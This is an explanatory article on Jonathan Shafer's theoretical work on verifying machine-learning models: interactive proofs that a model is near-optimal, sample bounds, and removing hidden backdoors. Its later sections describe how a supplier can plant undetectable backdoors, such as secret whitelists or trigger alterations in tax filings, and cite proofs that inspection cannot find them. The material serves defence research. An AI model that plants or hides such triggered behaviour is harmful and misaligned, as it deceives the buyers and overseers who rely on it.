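# Jonathan Shafer's work and the prospects for verifiable AI

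## What does it mean to verify a model that someone else trained?

A machine learning model is a rule for turning inputs into predictions, such as a scan into a diagnosis or a loan application into a forecast of default. A training algorithm fits the rule to a large number of examples. The examples and computing power are expensive, so many users buy a finished model or rent access to one, and then have little evidence beyond the maker's word that it is any good. Jonathan Shafer, a theoretical computer scientist, and several co-authors study what users could rely on instead. Some of their results concern a model's overall accuracy, and others concern backdoors, meaning behaviour that a maker hides in a model and that appears only on selected inputs.

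Shafer took his PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, under Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award with Silvio Micali for giving cryptography its mathematical foundations. He then became a postdoc with Vinod Vaikuntanathan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and still held that post in July 2026, according to the author note in Mutreja and Shafer's *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (2026). His longest discussion of AI is in the preface to his dissertation, *Topics in the Theory of Learning* (2023). He describes AI there as unpredictable and lacking in theory, and remarks that talk of an existential risk to humanity is now widespread, which he finds disturbing. He gives no estimate of that risk. He proposes mathematics as the remedy. Codemakers lost to codebreakers for centuries until they learnt to prove their ciphers secure, and he hopes the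 study of learning will make similar progress. In the abstract of a January 2026 talk, *From Learning Theory to Cryptography*, he calls making AI systems behave as intended a central challenge. A longer version of the abstract, which the computer scientist Oded Goldreich posted with comments, ends with future work on alignment "against malicious and deceptive AI".

### The million-dollar model

In a March 2026 lecture at MIT, *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer described a seller who claims to have collected plenty of good data and trained a good model on it. The model scores 80% on a validation set, which the seller kept out of training, and costs $1,000,000. Should the buyer accept?

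The buyer can easily check part of the claim by running the model on fresh labelled examples and counting the mistakes. About 740 examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size. This number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of a random sample strays from the true average.

The buyer still does not know whether 80% is good. It is poor for telling cats from dogs, but it may be about the best anyone can do at forecasting which borrowers will default, because chance plays a large part in that. Shafer's advice on his slide is "Compare to benchmark!", and the hard part is finding out how well the benchmark does without repeating the seller's work.

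### Loss, hypothesis classes and the PAC model

Making this precise takes a few definitions. Write D for the population distribution, the unknown source of inputs x and correct labels y on which the buyer will use the model. With yes/no labels, the loss of a model h is the share of cases it gets wrong:

L_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

The seller's model has a loss of 20%. The benchmark is a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate models such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Write L_D(H) for the lowest loss that models in H can reach (strictly, the infimum, since there may be no single best one). A model h is "ε-good" if

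L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε,

so with ε = 0.02 a model passes if it is at most two percentage points worse than the best in the class.

The amount of data needed to find such a model depends on how rich the class is, which is usually measured by its VC dimension, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them yes or no, some model in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, each model in the class of thresholds on a line answers "yes" to every number above some cut-off and "no" to every number below it. This class shatters any single point but no pair, because no threshold answers "yes" to the smaller number and "no" to the larger, so d = 1.

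In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model of learning, the learner receives random labelled examples and must output an ε-good model with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever D is. The number of examples needed is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε². For a rich class, doubling d roughly doubles this number, and halving the margin ε quadruples it.

### From interactive proofs to PAC verification

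Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very limited computing power that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions, chosen partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the statement. In a common classroom example, the prover claims that two balls differ in colour, and the verifier is colour-blind. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly, but if they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier can therefore be confident that the colours differ without seeing the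 difference or trusting the prover.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020), which Shafer wrote with three co-authors, applies the idea to learning. The seller is the prover and the buyer is the verifier. Each has its own access to D and its own private coins. They exchange messages, and then the verifier outputs either a model h or "reject". In the simplest arrangement, the prover sends a model first, and the remaining messages help the verifier decide whether to trust it.

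A class H is PAC verifiable if there are a verifier V and an honest prover P that meet two conditions for every margin ε, every failure probability δ and every distribution D. The first is completeness. When V interacts with P,

Pr[h ≠ reject and L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The second is soundness. When V interacts with any prover P′ at all,

Pr[h = reject or L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Rejecting an honest prover counts as a failure, because honest sellers must be able to sell their models. With a dishonest prover, the only failure is accepting a bad model. Soundness must hold even if the dishonest prover has unlimited computing power and knows D exactly, so it doesn't rely, as much everyday cryptography does, on certain problems being too hard for an attacker's computers. An ordinary business must be able to act as the honest prover, so Goldwasser and colleagues require that both honest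 parties need only a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time and data.

The definition also has a looser version, with α·L_D(H) + ε in place of L_D(H) + ε. At α = 2, if the best model in the class errs on 10% of inputs, the verifier may accept one that errs on 20% plus ε.

Both conditions are satisfied by a pointless protocol in which the verifier ignores the prover, collects enough data and trains a model alone. Shafer's slides therefore include the requirement that "Verification must be cheaper than learning". The verifier can use fewer examples than learning requires, or examples that are easier to obtain, as when the prover needs queries (asking for the label of an input it chooses) but the verifier needs only random samples. The focus is on data because, as Mutreja and Shafer point out, theorists had already studied at length the difference in computation between finding an answer and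 checking one, while the difference in data was new.

They argue that if the gap is wide enough, a company could sell data collection and training as a single service and prove to each client that the result is good, while the client supplies only a small independent sample. Shafer makes the case in more political terms in the dissertation, arguing that a small firm or a private citizen could hand work to a large corporation or a government and still hold it to account. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest a use in science, where a checker could confirm some kinds of experimental result with less new data than a full replication takes.

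The guarantee is limited in two ways. It only compares the model with those in H, so if H contains only simple rules, an ε-good model can still perform much worse than a neural network, and no protocol can determine which class the buyer should name. Loss is also an average over D. A model that fails on one input in a million has almost the same loss as one that never fails, even if its maker picked that input on purpose, which is why backdoors need separate treatment.

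The benchmark also poses a practical problem, because many training algorithms in everyday use tend to work but come with no proof that they get near the best model in any class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a second kind of verification, which judges the verifier's model h against a particular algorithm A. The model must satisfy L_D(h) ≤ E[L_D(h_A)] + ε, where h_A is the output of A and E denotes the average over the algorithm's random choices and data. This seems closer to what a buyer of a modern model would want to know, namely whether it is about as good as the models the advertised method normally produces.

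### When a near-perfect model exists

Suppose first that some model in H makes no mistakes, so L_D(H) = 0. Theorists call this the realizable case. The benchmark is then known to be zero, so the buyer only has to check that the seller's model has a loss of at most ε.

In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, the prover sends a model and the verifier tests it on a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε². The verifier accepts if the measured loss, the share of examples the model gets wrong, is at most 0.9ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured loss is within ε/10 of the true loss with probability at least 9/10. The verifier therefore accepts a model with true loss up to 0.8ε, and rejects a model with true loss above ε, with at least that probability. An honest prover can pass because a perfect model exists and the prover has the data to get close to it.

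For ε = 0.1, about 15,000 examples are enough, whatever the value of d. Learning requires a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε, which is on the order of a hundred million when d is ten million. The saving grows with d without limit. The argument still works if the best model in the class has loss at most ε/2.

### When nobody knows how good the best model is

In the general case, which theorists call agnostic, the buyer has no guarantee about L_D(H). The buyer can measure the left side of L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε as before, but the right side is hard to determine. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a model with a loss of 15%, which might be excellent or very poor compared with the rest of its class.

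An artificial example shows why a small sample can't tell a buyer whether a model is close to the best in H. Suppose H shatters a set of a million inputs, and D picks among them with equal chance. In one world, the label is a fresh coin toss every time an input comes up, so every model has a loss of 50%. In another world, a single coin toss fixed each input's label permanently, so some model in H matches every label and L_D(H) = 0. If a buyer draws a hundred examples, the inputs will all be different about 199 times out of 200, and then the labels look like coin tosses in both worlds. Suppose the seller offers a model that is wrong half the time. The buyer measures a loss of roughly 50% in either world, even though the model is as good as possible in the first and far worse than the best model in H in the second.

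The seller has far more data and knows which is the case, but a seller with a bad model has every reason to claim that the labels are mostly noise. A prover can show that the best loss in the class is at most 15% by producing a model with a loss of 15%, which the verifier can test. Showing that the best loss is at least 15% is harder, because the prover must establish that every model in H, possibly infinitely many, has a loss of at least 15%, and no single model can show that. The verifier therefore needs a certificate of loss, which is evidence that it can check with few samples and that proves a lower bound on the loss of every model in the class. Whether such a certificate exists depends on the class.

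### Why a proof of correct training is not enough

Cryptographers already have general protocols for delegating a computation. A client sends a program and its input to a powerful server, and the server returns the output with a proof that it ran the program faithfully. A natural way to verify a model would be to ask the seller only for such a proof about the training run.

Goldwasser and colleagues reject this approach for two reasons. First, in a delegation protocol both sides know the input and agree on it, but in the market for models the seller gathers the data. If the data are skewed, through malice or carelessness, a valid proof of computation shows only that the training was run correctly on the wrong examples. Second, even with perfect data, training can go exactly as prescribed and still turn out badly. A neural network may get stuck at a poor solution that no small adjustment improves,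 and the buyer should refuse that model even though the seller did everything it promised.

PAC verification instead checks whether the model's loss is close enough to the best in the class. How the seller arrived at the model doesn't matter, so one copied from a rival or found by luck can pass. Goldwasser and colleagues also hope this approach will be faster, because protocols that cover every possible computation are often impractical and a protocol for one learning problem can exploit its structure. However, an efficient PAC verification protocol has to be designed for a particular kind of class, whereas a delegation protocol works for any training program.

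The objection to proofs of computation doesn't apply when the buyer owns a large, trustworthy random sample from D and lacks only the computers. If the sample is as big as learning requires, and the agreed algorithm finds the model in H with the fewest mistakes on it, then learning theory guarantees that the result is ε-good with high probability, so the buyer needs only a proof that the seller ran the algorithm correctly. This saves the buyer computation, but the sample must still grow in proportion to d, so the buyer must already have the data that the seller was supposed to provide.

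## When is checking a model cheaper than training one?

The answer depends on whether the prover can supply a certificate of loss and how much data the verifier needs to check it. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with thresholds on a line.

### A certificate of loss for thresholds

Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1. The prover names two points, a and b, with a ≤ b. Let A be the set of examples to the left of a labelled "yes", and B the set of examples at b or higher labelled "no". A threshold with its cut-off at a or higher labels everything to the left of a "no", so it gets all of A wrong. A threshold with its cut-off below a labels everything at b or higher "yes", so it gets all of B wrong. If A and B each have probability ℓ under D, every threshold has a loss of at least ℓ.

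Suppose ℓ = 8% and the prover's model has a loss of 15%. The verifier can estimate the probabilities of A and B and the model's loss from one modest random sample. The best threshold has a loss of at least 8%, so the model's loss is less than twice the best possible. The verifier can't conclude more, because a threshold with a loss of 9% might still exist.

An honest prover can always find a certificate for half of the best loss. Suppose the best cut-off, t, has a loss of 16%, with 10% of all examples being "yes" examples to its left and 6% being "no" examples to its right. The prover moves a leftwards from t until the "yes" examples to the left of a make up only 8% of all examples. The interval between a and t then contains the other 2%. It must also contain at least 2% in "no" examples, because otherwise a cut-off at a would have a lower loss than t. The prover can therefore move b leftwards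 from t until B also reaches 8%, without passing a.

Checking a certificate saves no data for a single threshold. The VC dimension is 1, so learning already takes few examples, and the verifier needs about as many to check the certificate as to find a good threshold on its own.

### Checking d certificates together

Checking a model takes fewer examples than training one when Goldwasser and colleagues cut the line into d segments and give each segment its own cut-off. This class has VC dimension d, so learning it takes on the order of d/ε² examples. For each segment, the prover sends a pair of points and claims that both of the pair's regions have weight ℓ_i. The sum of the ℓ_i is then a lower bound on the loss of every model in the class.

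Estimating all 2d weights separately would take about as many examples as learning, so the verifier tests them together. Each random example falls either into one of the 2d regions or outside them all, so the prover's claimed weights amount to a probability distribution over 2d + 1 outcomes. The verifier only has to decide whether its sample comes from that distribution or from one far from it. Statisticians call this identity testing, and the number of examples it needs grows with the square root of the number of outcomes.

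The square root comes from counting coincidences. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, a group of 23 people has about a 50% chance that two share a birthday. If birthdays bunch together, shared ones become more common, so a statistician can detect the bunching with far less data than it takes to estimate the frequency of each day.

The prover sends a single message containing the model, the certificate and the claimed bound ℓ. The verifier accepts if the identity test passes and the model's measured loss is at most 2ℓ plus a small margin. With high probability, an accepted model has a loss of at most 2·L_D(H) + ε. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without a prover, even learning to within twice the best loss takes on the order of d/log d examples, so the factor of 2 doesn't explain the saving.

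At realistic sizes, the verifier can need more examples than learning does. Its bound grows as √d·log d/ε⁶. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million examples even without the logarithm and constants, compared with about one million for learning. At this ε, the verifier needs fewer examples than learning only when d exceeds roughly 100 million. Goldwasser and colleagues expected a better identity test to reduce ε⁶ to ε². The honest prover also needs on the order of d³/ε⁴ examples, far more than learning requires, because the test is certain to pass a claim only when the claim is almost exactly right.

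### The interactive Goldreich-Levin protocol

A verifier can also use data that is easier to obtain than the prover's. In the second protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover can make queries, while the verifier has only random examples. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and a fixed function f determines every label without error.

The protocol relies on parities. A parity is a function that indicates whether the number of ones in a set T of positions in the string is odd. Any yes/no function f can be written as a weighted sum of parities. If a parity's weight has size τ, then either the parity or its opposite agrees with f on a fraction 1/2 + τ/2 of inputs. The class to verify consists of functions with few non-zero weights and includes decision trees.

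Given a list of the heavy parities (those with large weights), the verifier could estimate each weight from random examples and add the parities up into a model. A superfluous parity on the list does no harm, but a missing one can ruin the model. There are 2^n parities, too many to check one by one, and finding the heavy ones from random examples alone is infeasible if a hardness assumption called learning parity with noise holds. An algorithm published by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin in 1989 finds them using queries. Here the verifier runs a version of that algorithm and gets the labels from the prover, in rounds of four steps:

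1. The verifier draws m random examples, where m is about log₂(40n/τ⁴), and secretly picks one of the n positions, i*. It flips bit i* in each input and forms the set H of all strings that it can make by combining the results with XOR (bitwise addition without carrying). It sends the prover a randomly chosen basis of H, meaning a small set of strings that generates the rest.
2. The prover takes every string in H, flips each of the n positions in turn, and returns the label of every string this produces.
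3. Flipping bit i* a second time restores the verifier's original inputs, so the prover has unknowingly labelled them too. The verifier compares those answers with the labels it already has, and rejects if any differ.
4. The verifier works out the heavy parities. Flipping a bit changes a parity's answer exactly when that position belongs to T. For each position, the verifier compares the label of the flipped string with the parity's value on the unflipped one, and takes a majority vote over H. It doesn't know the parity's values on H, but they all follow from the values on the basis, so it tries every possibility and lists the parities that come out.

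The prover can't tell which strings the verifier already knows. If it lies about more than a share τ/4 of the labels for some position, the verifier has a 1/n chance of having picked that position, and if so, catches a lie with probability at least τ/4. If the prover lies about no more than that share at any position, the lies are too few to overturn the majority votes. Each round therefore has at least a τ/(4n) chance of catching harmful lies, and the verifier runs enough rounds that they are unlikely to go undetected. All the rounds can run in parallel, so the two parties exchange only two messages.

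For 100-bit inputs and τ = 0.1, each round is guaranteed to catch a dishonest prover with a probability of at least 1 in 4,000. Under the proof's formulas, a 5% failure probability requires about 17,000 rounds of 26 random examples each, or about 450,000 examples in total, and the prover has to supply more than six billion labels in every round. The result shows that random examples can suffice for verification where learning seems to need queries, but the protocol is impractical in this form.

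In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) designed a verifier for which the number of examples needed no longer depends on n, only on the number of parities sought and the accuracy required. They also generalized the technique of hiding known examples. The verifier writes out its queries in advance, puts a known example in a random slot, and sends the whole list to the prover. This works when each query, seen alone, looks like a random input and the verifier can build the other queries around the known one. They used the technique to verify functions that depend on only k of the n input bits, again with a number of examples that does not grow with n. For a class of shallow circuits with XOR gates, their guarantee is weaker because the accepted model's loss can exceed the best loss by a factor that grows slowly with n.

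### How large can the saving be?

Mutreja and Shafer returned to models on a line and improved the protocol. Each model in their class outputs "yes" inside any of its d intervals and "no" elsewhere. (The class has VC dimension 2d, which differs from d only by a constant factor.) The prover divides the line into d/ε cells of equal probability and states how much "yes" and "no" weight each cell holds. A model's 2d endpoints can cut through at most 2d cells, whose total probability is at most 2ε. The table of cells therefore determines the loss of every model in the class to within a small multiple of ε, and the verifier can use it to find a near-best model. Checking the table by identity testing over d/ε outcomes takes about √(d/ε)/ε² samples, or √d/ε^2.5. The protocol guarantees a loss of at most L_D(H) + ε, without the factor of 2.

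They also proved that every protocol, for any class, needs at least about √d/ε² random examples. The argument adapts the earlier example of two worlds. The class shatters d equally likely inputs, and in the first world every label is a fair coin toss. In the second, each input has a randomly chosen favoured label, "yes" or "no", which comes up with probability 1/2 + ε. A model that always predicts the favoured label there has a loss of 1/2 − ε, compared with 1/2 for any model in the first world. A dishonest prover in the second world can behave exactly as an honest one would in the first, so the verifier has to tell the worlds apart using its own data.

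An input that appears once doesn't help distinguish the two worlds, because its label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" in both. When an input appears twice, its two labels agree with probability 1/2 in the first world and 1/2 + 2ε² in the second. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ pairs of examples with the same input. A sample of m examples contains about m²/(2d) such pairs, so m has to be on the order of √d/ε². This rough count gives the same bound as the proof, which relies on a theorem of Liam Paninski. The bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows D exactly.

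Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, have since closed the remaining gap for unions of intervals. They assume for simplicity that the honest prover knows D exactly, though they suspect that a prover with only samples could manage too. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the figures are:

| Task | Examples needed | For d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 |
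|---|---|---|
| Learning without a prover | d/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Verifying unions of intervals (Mutreja and Shafer) | √d/ε^2.5 | 32,000 |
| Verifying unions of intervals (Bun and colleagues) | √d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Floor for every class | √d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Honest prover in Mutreja and Shafer's protocol | d²/ε⁴ | 1,000,000,000,000 |

In the last row, the buyer needs about a thirtieth as much data, but an honest seller needs a million times as much as training takes. The seller has to know the weight of every cell very precisely, whereas training only requires finding one good model. A seller could spread the cost of collecting this data over many buyers who share the same D, but it would make no commercial sense for a single sale.

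Checking can also save much less than a square-root factor. For unions of k separate rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions, Bun and colleagues give a protocol that scales as k^(6/7), ignoring logarithmic factors and a large power of 1/ε. At k = 10,000, this saves a factor of less than four, which the ignored factors would outweigh.

For some classes, verification takes almost as many examples as training. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one from randomly chosen models on 2d² inputs, each of which answers "no" on exactly half of the inputs. Suppose every correct label is "yes". The best model is the one whose "no" answers fall on the rarest inputs, so the verifier has to find out which inputs are rare. With far fewer than d examples, it sees hardly any input twice, and its sample looks as if all inputs were equally likely. Verification therefore takes on the order of d examples, while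 the VC dimension is at most about d·log d. However, this result only covers proper verification, in which the accepted model must belong to the class. If the buyer will take any model, the prover can offer the rule "always answer yes", which the verifier can check with a few examples.

### Why query delegation escapes the floor

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler method, query delegation, in which the number of labelled examples the verifier needs doesn't depend on d. The verifier draws as many unlabelled inputs as learning requires and asks the prover to label them. It checks the prover's labels against on the order of log(1/δ)/ε labelled examples of its own, then trains a model on the prover's labels. A few wrong labels may go undetected, but an algorithm that picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the data tolerates a small share of them.

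The method needs two assumptions. The verifier must know the input distribution, or at least be able to draw unlabelled inputs easily, so that the prover cannot skew the choice of inputs. The labels must also be noiseless, meaning that a fixed function determines the label of every input. The lower bound does not apply under the second assumption, because the two worlds in that argument differ only in how noisy labels behave when an input repeats. The verifier still needs a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to d, and it still has to do the training.

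Noiseless labels are plausible when the label is a matter of record, such as whether a program compiles. They are less plausible for loan defaults, since one of two applicants with identical forms can default while the other repays. Gur and colleagues show that if labels are noiseless and the honest prover may have unlimited computing power, about 1/ε labelled examples are enough to verify any class. They conclude that this model of verification becomes trivial unless honest provers have to be efficient.

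### Statistical algorithms, games and public certificates

Mutreja and Shafer extend verification to statistical query algorithms, which rely on estimates of what share of the population has some property, accurate to within a tolerance τ, rather than on individual examples. The verifier runs the algorithm, sends each batch of queries to the prover and spot-checks the answers by identity testing. If the queries in a batch divide the population into s cells, the verifier needs about √s/τ² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the method saves data only when s is small. In one of their examples, a verifier checks the result of a simple greedy algorithm on a network of n nodes using about √n random links, while running the algorithm without a prover takes on the order of n.

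In *Protocols for Verifying Smooth Strategies in Bandits and Games*, Christ, Reichman and Shafer (2025) apply the idea to choosing actions. In a multi-armed bandit, a player faces many actions with unknown average payoffs and learns about an action only by trying it. Their protocols verify that a strategy is within ε of optimal with provably fewer trials than learning requires, and the number of trials grows more slowly than the number of actions. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. The strategies must be smooth, meaning they don't put too much probability on any one action. Without a condition like this, a verifier that tries only a fraction of the actions could easily miss a single excellent one. The same protocols can check an approximate equilibrium in a game, where every player uses a smooth strategy and none can gain much by switching to another.

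In Mutreja and Shafer's protocol for statistical query algorithms, the seller has to answer each buyer's questions separately. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) instead have the seller publish one certificate for all buyers. It lists every query the training algorithm made, with the answers. A buyer reruns the algorithm using the listed answers, rejects if it makes a query that isn't on the list, and then checks all the answers against a sample of its own. Running an algorithm that makes k queries, each depending on earlier answers, takes about √k/τ² examples. Checking it takes only about (log k)/τ², because the queries are fixed before the buyer draws its sample. For algorithms that use randomness, the guarantee is weaker and relies on an idealised model of cryptographic hashing.

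### Which problems are still open?

Goldwasser and colleagues ended their paper with a list of open problems. Mutreja and Shafer solved the most specific one by removing the factor of 2 from the protocol for d thresholds.

The largest open question was to find a quantity that predicts how many samples it takes to verify a class, as the VC dimension does for learning. The VC dimension itself can't do this for proper verification, because two classes with the same VC dimension d can need very different numbers of samples: about √d for unions of intervals and about d for the class of random half-and-half models. Bun and colleagues have made the most progress. Their verifier receives a full description of D from the prover and tests only for errors that would change the loss of some model in the class. They show that this kind of testing is nearly equivalent to PAC verification, and they prove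 a lower bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in the class can fit random labels on inputs from a particular distribution. The question remains open because their upper and lower bounds for the testing problem still differ by a square.

Goldwasser and colleagues also asked for efficient protocols for learning tasks that people use in practice. The classes covered so far are mostly intervals, rectangles, sparse sums of parities and small circuits, which are far from the neural networks that companies sell. Statistical queries come closest, because they can express gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. However, the buyer in Ngo and Kim's scheme has to repeat the algorithm's entire computation. The certificate for a model with a billion parameters trained for a million steps would also have 10^15 entries, if each component of each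 gradient counts as one query. Ngo and Kim prove that heavy computation can't be avoided in general within this framework. To guarantee that a model is near the best in a class of VC dimension d, a verifier restricted to statistical queries must make a number of them that is exponential in √d. For d = 10,000, that is on the order of 2^100, ignoring the constant in the exponent.

Another question was what happens when the prover and the verifier have different data, for example when the prover's labels contain fewer errors. Ngo and Kim answer the part about safety by showing that a verifier who accepts a certificate can rely on it for the verifier's own population, even if the prover trained on a different one. But their guarantee that an honest prover will pass holds only when the two populations are the same. It is still unknown whether a prover with better data can use that data to help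 the verifier.

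## Can hidden backdoors be removed without being found?

PAC verification limits a model's average loss, and a backdoor can leave the average almost unchanged. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen filings for fraud. Human auditors examine only the filings that the model flags. The supplier, a company named Eve, delivers a model that classifies 90% of randomly drawn filings correctly, but Eve has hidden a backdoor in it. The backdoor could be a secret whitelist of people whose filings always pass and a blacklist of people who usually get audited. It could also let Eve sell a service to tax evaders, in which any fraudulent filing passes after a tiny change that only Eve can work out, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street".

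Accuracy tests are unlikely to expose this. Among 100 million filers, a whitelist of 1,000 people changes the model's accuracy by at most a thousandth of a percentage point. A test on 10,000 random filings would include someone from the list about one time in ten, and a wrong answer about that person would be mixed in with roughly a thousand ordinary mistakes. The evasion service is even harder to notice, because the altered filings hardly ever occur unless Eve's customers submit them.

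### Backdoors that no inspection can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the tax authority could inspect the model itself and still miss a backdoor, however skilled its inspectors are. Their broadest result applies to any classifier and to inspectors with black-box access, who can run the model but can't see its code or parameters. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient algorithm with this access can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. For two simple types of model built on random features, they also proved that even an inspector who sees all the parameters and the training data can't tell whether there is a backdoor. Quanta Magazine (2023) described the focus on relatively simple models as a limitation that came with the mathematical rigour.

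These proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, and AI systems found several surprising algorithms in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. The new algorithm takes subexponential time, but detecting a backdoor in the relevant sense requires a polynomial-time algorithm, which would be much faster. One of the proofs for inspectors with full access relies on the hardness of planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected nodes in a random network. A well-known algorithm already solved planted clique in far less than exponential time, so the October result changes little for that proof.

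The other proof relies on lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, uses the October work to derive a subexponential attack on some of these problems, but doesn't claim that the attack is practical. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice cryptography, which three independent researchers confirmed to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). A group of cryptographers called the method "galactic" because it would need absurd amounts of computation at the sizes in use today (Naru News, *What is lattice-based cryptography*, 2026). The US National Security Agency then urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*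 (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said this warning concerned separate weaknesses. By 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in actual use.

The lattice assumption is therefore less secure than it was, at least against quantum computers. The backdoor proof uses a problem related to the one Anthropic attacked, so the attack doesn't necessarily apply to it, and no published result makes these backdoors detectable on an ordinary computer. The black-box result is more secure because it relies on digital signatures, which cryptographers can also build from hash functions, without lattices. The defence by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues doesn't depend on any of these assumptions, because its guarantees hold even if the model's maker has unlimited computing power.

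### Correcting a program without finding its faults

Washing your hands removes germs you can't see, and does no harm if there are none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues base a similar way to remove backdoors from models on random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. A problem has this property if one can compute the answer on any input from answers on random inputs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (wrapping round after n − 1, as a clock does) but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calls the program three times:

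1. The first call computes x + u.
2. The second call computes y − u.
3. The third call adds the two results.

The u cancels, so if all three answers are right, the result is x + y. This happens with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. The user repeats the procedure with a new u each time and takes the majority answer. That answer is wrong about 1% of the time after 101 repetitions and about 0.05% of the time after 201. The user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

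The example relies on the errors being scattered. A malicious programmer could corrupt every addition whose correct answer is 7. This would affect only one addition in n, but the third call would fail whenever x + y = 7. To defeat a backdoor, each query must look like a random draw from all possible inputs, no matter which input the user cares about.

### What counts as a clean model?

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any procedure that adversarially picks one of the many models with loss at most ε₀ on the population distribution D. A backdoor mitigator has black-box access to the suspect model f and can draw random labelled examples from D. A global mitigator produces a new model, while a local mitigator produces a prediction for a single input. As with verification, both must use fewer resources than training.

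They define security by what they call canonicalisation. The defender chooses a clean source of models, G_ideal, which may depend on D but not on f. It could be an honest training algorithm, for example. Let G be the distribution of the mitigator's output g. The mitigator is secure if, for every f with loss at most ε₀,

distance(G, G_ideal) ≤ μ(s) and Pr[L_D(g) ≤ ε₁] ≥ 1 − μ(s),

where μ(s) becomes negligible as the defender raises the security parameter s, at the cost of more work. In the strictest version, the distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. If it is 0.001, then no matter how Eve built the model, the chance that a given person's filing passes is within 0.1 percentage points of what it would be under the clean source. A weaker version, for numerical predictions, requires the output on every input to be within δ of the clean prediction,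 except with negligible probability.

The cleaned model can still be wrong about a particular filing, because an honestly trained model could be too, but Eve can no longer influence which filings it gets wrong.

The guarantee requires the suspect model to have a loss of at most ε₀, which the buyer can test on random labelled examples. The true labels must also have a simple form, such as being close to a linear function of the inputs. The buyer can test this in some special cases but in general has to assume it, and there is no guarantee if the assumption is false. Eve can design the model in any way but must have no influence over D.

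### Removing every backdoor at once

The global mitigator applies when the inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function. A function is τ-heavy if, when it is written as a weighted sum of parities, every nonzero weight is at least τ in size. For example, the rule "yes if bits 3 and 8 are both one" is τ-heavy with τ = 1/2.

If the suspect model is accurate enough, each of its weights differs from the true weight by at most τ/3. With τ = 1/2, the parities that matter then have a weight of at least 0.33 in the suspect model, and the others have at most 0.17. The mitigator runs the Goldreich-Levin algorithm on the suspect model to list all the parities above a cut-off between these two values. With overwhelming probability, the list is the same whatever Eve has done. The mitigator then builds a new model using only this list and its own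 labelled examples, as the verifier does in the interactive Goldreich-Levin protocol.

The theorem applies only if the suspect model is very accurate. With yes/no labels, the model's error rate can be at most (τ/12)², or one input in 576 for τ = 1/2. Since τ can't exceed 1 here, this limit is never above 0.7%, so the theorem wouldn't cover a tax model that is 90% accurate.

The number of labelled examples doesn't depend on n, and the mitigator mainly saves computing time. For a class that includes all decision trees of depth log₂ n, it runs in polynomial time. The standard algorithm for learning these functions from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or roughly 10^30 for n = 1,000, and theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. However, τ can be as small as 2/n for this class. At n = 1,000, the suspect model could be wrong on at most one input in 36 million,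 and confirming that would take more than 36 million labelled examples.

### Cleaning one prediction at a time

The local mitigators predict numbers, and assume that the inputs are uniform over a bounded convex region, such as a ball, in n dimensions. Suppose the labels are close to a linear function and the buyer wants a trustworthy prediction for an input x*, which Eve may have targeted. The mitigator proceeds as follows:

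1. It draws a random point x from the region and follows the line from x* through x to the edge.
2. It picks a second point x′ on this line, in such a way that x′ on its own is also uniform over the region.
3. It asks the suspect model for its predictions at x and x′, fits a straight line to the two values and reads off the value at x*.
4. It repeats this many times, discards pairs of points that are too close together and outputs the median.

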